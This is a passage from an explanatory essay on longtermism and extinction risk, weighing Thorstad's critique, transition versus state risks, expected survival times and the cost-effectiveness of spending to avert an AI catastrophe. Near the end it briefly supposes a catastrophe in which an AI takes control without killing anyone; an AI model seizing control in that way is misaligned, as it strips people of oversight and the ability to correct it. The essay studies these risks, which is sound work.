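*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, rejects the assumption that risk stays constant. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. According to the critique, the first figure is believable but the second is far too low. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, which continue for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Superintelligence may be a transition risk, which humanity faces only once. If humanity gets through the transition, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the danger may not return.

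This is a good reason not to count the AI risk again in every century, but by itself it doesn't make the stakes astronomical. AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century. If the AI risk vanished after a successful transition and the other risks stayed the same, the remaining risk would be nearly 7% a century. Removing a tenth of this century's total risk would then gain about 0.25*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk never fell.

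Later technologies could also bring dangerous transitions. Each might be dangerous only once, but if a new one arrived every century, humanity would still face a recurring risk. The transition argument therefore leads to a very safe future only if the transitions stop or something makes the later ones safe. The critique suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might do this, and puts the chance that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

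Uncertainty about later risk is another, less speculative reason to place a higher value on preventing an AI catastrophe. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected survival time is 5,500 years. Averaging the two risks first gives only about 1,800 years. Most of the expected survival time comes from the lower-risk case, so using a single best guess for *q* will usually underestimate it.

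### What remains without the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is false, preventing an AI catastrophe is still very valuable. A gain of 0.1*v* is a tenth of all the good in a century of human life, which is small only compared with claims about millions of years. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and says that his argument does little to challenge those efforts.

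He quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today, the spending would save at least 80,000 lives in expectation, at no more than $12,500 each. The best global health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, and rich countries often spend millions per life saved on safety measures. This fits Bernard's view that, counting only the next few generations, work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health. The estimate is a judgement, though, and a catastrophe in which an AI took control without killing anyone would need a separate calculation.

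Lasting protection matters relatively more if AI is not the last great danger. If later technologies keep the risk at 5% a century, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk gains 0.4*v*, while removing a tenth of the risk in every later century would gain about 1.8*v*. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could reduce risk in the very distant future. But at 5% a century humanity would last only about 2,000 years on average, so the protection would not have to last for millions of years. Better detection of new diseases, or a habit of testing dangerous technologies before releasing them, might help against several dangers in turn.

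Counting only people now alive also changes which precautions seem worthwhile. A fifty-year delay that made AI much safer would be well worth accepting for anyone who cares mainly about the next million years. But most of today's adults would die before they could benefit from any cures that AI found.
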